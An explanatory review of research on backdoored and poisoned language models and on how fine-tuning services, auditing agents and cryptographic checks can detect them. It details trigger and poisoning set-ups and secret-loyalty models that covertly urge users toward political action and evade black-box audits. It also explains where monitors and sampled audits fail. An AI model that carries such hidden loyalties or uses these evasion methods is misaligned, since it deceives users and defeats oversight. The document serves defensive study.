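Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that payloads containing new information need more repetition. They added questions about fictional users to a fine-tuning dataset, with random codes as the answers. This resembles a backdoor because a particular question produces a planted answer that the base model could not have learned. An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of those bits for codes that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 for codes that appeared four times, and 23.8 for codes that appeared 16 times.

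With reinforcement learning, the same adapter stored none of the codes. The model earned a reward only for a correct answer, so training could not reinforce answers it never gave. For the two-digit codes that appeared most often, the model made 1,536 attempts and guessed correctly at most ten times. It never guessed an eight-digit code. A customer limited to reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader would therefore struggle to install a payload that the base model almost never produces by chance. A grader that gave partial credit might do better, but Tan and colleagues did not test one.

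### Payloads beyond the base's abilities

The planted codes show that a fine-tune can add short facts the base model never knew. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that adding a body of expert knowledge is much harder. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents without noticeably affecting the models' other abilities.

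They then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as an adversary would, by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered subjects. The training made two passes through the documents, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

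The cause is probably too little training rather than too little room. Two passes are probably too few to learn so many details, let alone connect them well enough to answer new questions. Stored word for word at 16 bits per token, the documents would take up about 2.4 billion bits, roughly a tenth of the model's capacity by Morris and colleagues' estimate. Pretraining had already used much of that capacity, but fine-tuning can overwrite it.

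The result is limited because O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, on models that were weak for their size. They also point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, so the main obstacle may be finding good data. WMDP, the set of documents and test questions they drew on, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also fails if the model gets the information elsewhere. The filtered models performed well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A backdoored agent that can search the web may therefore not need the knowledge in its weights.

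Most backdoor payloads don't need rare knowledge. The capital-city model only has to repeat the user's guess to agree that the capital of Peru is Quito. A model that can write working code was also trained on plenty of flawed code, and a model that gives good financial advice can also give bad advice. The adversary only has to teach the model when to use an ability it already has, so a few dozen examples can be enough.

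Filtering pretraining data works poorly against this kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic or harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. This hypothesis fits the results so far. If it is right, an honest, carefully filtered base model limits backdoors that offer dangerous expertise, but does little to stop those that give bad advice, insert bugs or favour somebody's interests.

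### Older attacks on newer models

The success rates in the original papers on these attacks don't reliably predict how much hidden behaviour a fine-tune can carry in a different model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated several published attacks using Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These models are newer than most of those in the original papers, but much smaller than today's leading ones.

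BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into the weights, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, but in later tests on six combinations of model and task, its success rate ranged from 0% to 40%. The 40% came from a model that sorted only 32% of news articles correctly into four categories, so that result means little. The failure on Qwen3-4B is more informative, because that model classified 82% of film reviews correctly, yet the attack worked on only 11% of reviews containing the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers dilute an edit made to only two layers.

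Another attack poisons examples in one language and relies on the backdoor spreading to others. In earlier work, its success rates generally exceeded 90% on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, but Li and colleagues found no transfer in any of 24 tests. Their result may be weak evidence against transfer, because some of the backdoors hardly worked in the language they were planted in. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, produced the payload in at most 1% of English tests after the English examples were poisoned.

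They also planted a backdoor in agents that carry out operating-system tasks. LoRA did not work at this scale, so they used full fine-tuning, with 156 clean examples and either 156 or 31 poisoned ones. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent produced the payload with and without the trigger.

| Model | 156 poisoned, trigger | 156 poisoned, no trigger | 31 poisoned, trigger | 31 poisoned, no trigger |
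|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 100 | 85 | 70 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0 |

When fine-tuned on more poisoned examples, every model produced the payload whenever the trigger was present, but most also produced it without the trigger, so the behaviour was no longer hidden. Only the smallest model learned the backdoor well from fewer poisoned examples. An adversary who wants a hidden payload therefore cannot keep adding poisoned examples until the trigger reliably produces it, and the right number of examples differs between models.

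Poisoning still worked when the trigger was a topic. With 1% of a 52,000-example dataset poisoned, models inserted a planted line of code into 65% to 72% of answers about Python and at most 1.5% of answers about comparable topics. A similar attempt to make the models negative about Joe Biden had the opposite effect, and about 70% of their answers about him were positive. Li and colleagues think the cause may be the model they used to write the poisoned examples, or the way it judged the answers.

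Li and colleagues mostly kept each attack's original settings, so a failure may mean only that the attack needs adjusting for the new model. The results show that these attacks do not transfer automatically, but they do not establish an upper limit on what a determined fine-tuner could plant.

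## What can a fine-tuning service or an outside tester see?

A customer who wants to plant a backdoor through a fine-tuning service has to send the service every poisoned example. The service also has the honest base, the finished model and the whole training run, so it can use any of the weight and activation comparisons described earlier. If it keeps the weights and only lets the customer query the model, it also sees every later prompt, including those with the trigger.

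The fine-tuning service has more information than any other inspector. The training file may even contain the examples that Kaneko's defender needs as labelled triggers, but the service doesn't know whether it does or which examples they are.

### What services offer and what they check

OpenAI will finish withdrawing from self-serve fine-tuning on January 6, 2027, when its remaining customers can no longer create new jobs. Eight days later it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the models customers have fine-tuned from them. According to the software company Tessl, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini after OpenAI's announcement in May 2026, and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude.

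Some services now give customers more control than a data file and a few settings. In November 2026, Microsoft opened a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Together AI offers similar control for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and the customer owns the result (*Together Post-Training*). Someone who writes the loop may be able to change the weights in ways that no dataset would, so the service has to inspect code as well as data. A customer who downloads the weights can also edit them after the last check.

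Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for harmful content in both the training data and the finished model's outputs. It was written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models Microsoft's customers could fine-tune. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft evaluates the partly trained model for safety before making it available for use.

The capital-city model would probably pass checks like these. Nothing about Quito is harmful, and standard test questions won't begin with "Quartz ledger:". More generally, examples that look harmless individually can still teach a model harmful behaviour, so filtering them one at a time is not enough.

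### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent judge each fine-tuning job as a whole. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the customer's examples, get a summary of the entire file, run code, and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to what it found in the data, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to each one. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

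The audits covered eight adversarial fine-tunes and five harmless ones. Each fine-tune was audited 20 times with each set of tools. All thirteen came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose defences had not blocked the eight attacks. One attack was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code after a trigger string. The harmless fine-tunes included deliberately difficult cases, such as training on Kashmiri and on insecure code written for teaching.

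The table gives the percentage of audits in which the agent caught an adversarial fine-tune, at three rates of false positives.

| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and questions | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
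| All of these, plus a summary of the file and code | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Data and questions, ten audits reviewed by another agent | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

Questioning the models without seeing the fine-tuning data was almost useless, because many of them misbehave only when prompted in the way the attack requires. The agent needed the data to work out which prompts to try. In the backdoor case, it could find the trigger string in the training examples, put it at the start of its own requests and see the fine-tuned model drop its safeguards.

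The best detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, 56.2%, depends on allowing a single false alarm, because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes. With a threshold strict enough to avoid it, the same tools caught 6.2% of attacks. Having another agent review ten audits looks more dependable, since it caught nearly half of the attacks with no false alarms.

Even at the better rate, a service would mostly investigate innocent customers. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs were adversarial, the agent would flag about 56 of them and about 1,000 harmless jobs, so only one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. Some of the false alarms identify a real problem, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A service would want to know about this weakening, but it isn't evidence of the customer's intentions. Egler and colleagues tried to mislead the agent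 and failed, though they expect that a sophisticated adversary could succeed.

A service that holds the weights can also use methods such as the LoRA adapter described in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The researchers attached the adapter to nine models with covert harmful training and condensed the answers into five guesses per run. The right behaviour was among the five in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models. This test is easier than Egler and colleagues' because every model had harmful training and wrong guesses were not penalised.

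### Secret loyalties

An outside tester usually has neither the data nor the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well such auditors detect a backdoor triggered by a kind of situation rather than a phrase. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. In their models, the principal was a politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

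They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Many were near misses, which had the right politician but no extreme views, or those views but a different politician, and in these the model refused. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes, and in at most 2.5% of near misses. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without the near misses, the loyalty appeared in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and 19% of those about another politician.

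Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows the condition that activates this loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the politician instead of the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each of the first four levels, the auditor tried five techniques based on hand-written prompts, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. At levels 1 to 3, no technique detected the loyalty in any model. Thirty answers are too few to show much, but the total for these levels across the three model sizes was 1,350. Once the auditor knew the politician, detection rose to between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model, also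 failed to tell the loyal models from untrained ones at levels 1 to 3.

At level 5, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so a tester needs a baseline. Lamerton and Roger repeated the hand-written tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names. The model gave loyal answers 18% of the time with the right name and 4% to 8% of the time with four wrong names.

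An auditor could in principle search for a loyalty by trying many principals and conditions. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations per model, and the search would still fail if the right principal or condition wasn't on the lists.

### Less poison in the data

A fine-tuning service would have the training conversations. To test how well reading them exposes the poisoning, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, mixing the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. Each model was trained on poisoned conversations about the same number of times. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture on a scale of concern from 1 to 5.

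| Poison in the data | Loyalty appears when it should | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poisoned training data did not clearly weaken the loyalty, and the hand-written prompts still revealed almost nothing. Even at level 4, no technique succeeded more than once in 30 answers.

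The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33%, apparently because there was less poison in the samples, not because the monitor got worse at recognising it. It gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, while the expected number of poisoned conversations per hundred fell from about 12 to 6 and then 3. If the same pattern held with 0.1% poison, about 98% of the conversations the monitor flagged would be harmless.

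Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true for this payload, since anyone who reads an assistant urging political violence will see that something is wrong. If the loyalty only slanted the assistant's software recommendations, a reader would have much less to notice. They also warn that more sophisticated training data may get past such a monitor.

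A broad trigger requires the adversary to use more training examples. In the same set-up, a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full file of 60,000. With so few examples, though, the fixed backdoor was not well hidden, because it misfired on up to 21% of other inputs. Reducing that to 1% took about 16,000 examples.

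### Other tests that need only outputs

Output-only tests can work when a model has memorised its fine-tuning data. One such test repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifts towards what the model learned in fine-tuning. In an August 2026 experiment on six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, chains of up to ten steps from ordinary prompts set off backdoors in five of the six. Repeating the same prompts without the feedback worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. About one chain in five succeeded, so a tester has to run several. The tester also has to be able to recognise a malicious answer.

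Poison is also easier to detect if it has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for fine-tunes that insert biased content into every answer on some task, such as summarising. The tester queries the suspect and its base, finds the tasks on which next-word probabilities have changed, and then looks for content that keeps recurring in the answers. This works because the payload appears whenever someone uses the task, which a backdoor is designed to prevent.

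### When the service is the adversary

An honest customer of a dishonest service knows what data it sent, but often sees only the finished model's outputs. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a platform that charges by the token and so profits if it secretly trains its models to give longer answers. An auditor who has the original model and knows about this incentive can test for such training statistically. But a customer looking for a backdoor doesn't know what to measure, and Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to construct one that no feasible number of queries would reveal. The customer therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

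*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes vTune, a method that uses a backdoor to let customers check whether a service did any training on their file. The customer alters less than 1% of the examples so that a random phrase in the prompt goes with a random signature in the answer. If the finished model produces the signatures, the service must have trained on the file, because a model that had never seen it would almost never guess them. If the chance of guessing one signature were one in a thousand, the chance of guessing ten out of ten would be 10⁻³⁰. In the paper's tests, which included GPT-4, the probabilities were around 10⁻⁴⁰.

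*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vTune catches only a service that skips fine-tuning completely. A service that trains on the customer's file and then adds a backdoor would pass.

### Repeating parts of the run

Later methods check the computation. The service keeps records of its training, and somebody repeats parts of it to see whether the results match.

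Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. This makes it harder to check a training run by repeating it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a run can repeat exactly on one machine and still give different numbers on another. A checker can allow for small differences, but then a dishonest service could hide changes within that tolerance, a danger that *Hawkeye* (2026) also raises. An early scheme called proof-of-learning had this weakness, and researchers found practical attacks on it.

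The remedy is to make the numbers match exactly. *Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's graphics processors bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Open-1B is a model built so that anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining on common hardware and get identical results.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, apply exact repetition to fine-tuning:

1. The service records every training step and regularly saves the complete state of the run, including the state of its random number generator.
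2. When training ends, it seals the records with cryptographic hashes, so that it can't change them later.
3. Only then does a random draw decide which steps the auditor will check.
4. The auditor, who may be the customer, restarts from a saved state and repeats the chosen steps. Any difference from the sealed record counts as a failure.

If k of N steps would fail the check and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of catching the service is

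1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

These odds are good enough to catch a service that cheats to save money, because it has to skip many steps to save much. But a service can write a backdoor directly into the weights between two steps, which leaves only one bad step to find (k = 1), and the chance of catching it is s/N. To reach 90%, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200 steps, which is close to repeating the whole job. The real odds are a little better, because restarting from an earlier saved state also covers some neighbouring steps.

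Xia and colleagues also try to focus the checks on steps where the loss or the weights change unusually. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the service had skipped updates. A large edit to the weights might stand out too, unless the service falsified its report of the change. Their live tests covered false reports, skipped updates and altered learning rates, but no backdoors.

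Exact repetition worked in all 2,100 replayed steps, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower. The auditor needed matching hardware and access to the data and the weights.

### Checks on weights that the customer may not see

A service with a proprietary model won't give a customer the weights. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, still lets the customer check the training by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. AFTUNE divides training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps, and the service commits to the numbers that enter and leave each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check, and the enclave recomputes them and returns only the verdict. AFTUNE added 11% to 28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model and needed at least 179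 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples.

A check of ten random blocks out of 1,000 has about a 65% chance of catching a service that tampered with 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it tampered with one. Jin and colleagues suggest that a customer worried about poisoned data should check the first block of layers at every step, because the data enters there. Checking only those blocks should reveal added or altered examples, but it would miss a direct edit to later layers.

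AFTUNE also covers the model in use, because a service could fine-tune honestly, pass every check on the training, and then answer the customer's queries with a different model.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid sampling. They let the service prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a released model was trained from a public base model, using an agreed training program and a dataset the trainer had committed to. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers every stage of LoRA training and reports results on models with billions of parameters. The main difficulty has been the amount of computation these proofs require. According to Zhang and colleagues, one earlier system needed 15 minutes per training step for a network with only about 10 million parameters. Jin and colleagues think the computation required still limits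 such proofs to LoRA.

| Evidence | What it excludes | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own markers (vTune) | A service that never trained on the file | A backdoor added to an otherwise honest run |
| Sampled steps or blocks (Xia and colleagues, Jin and colleagues) | Widespread tampering, with a known probability | One edit in a part that nobody checked |
| A proof of every step (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Any edit or extra data between the base and the result | Poison in the agreed data, or a backdoor in the base |

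A complete proof would remove most of the power that weight access gives the service, because the service could no longer edit the weights or add examples to the data the customer chose. If the customer's file already contains poison, perhaps from a contractor, the proof will still confirm that the service trained on it faithfully. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their audits for the same reason.

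The proof also starts from a fingerprint of the base model, which shows that the service used the published model. Checking whether the published model was honest would require a separate audit of pretraining, like the one Open-1B allows.

The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because of attacks like the random-feature backdoor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes a rule for choosing random seeds part of the agreed program. This protects the customer only if the service can't pick the seeds itself, or try many and keep the one it likes.
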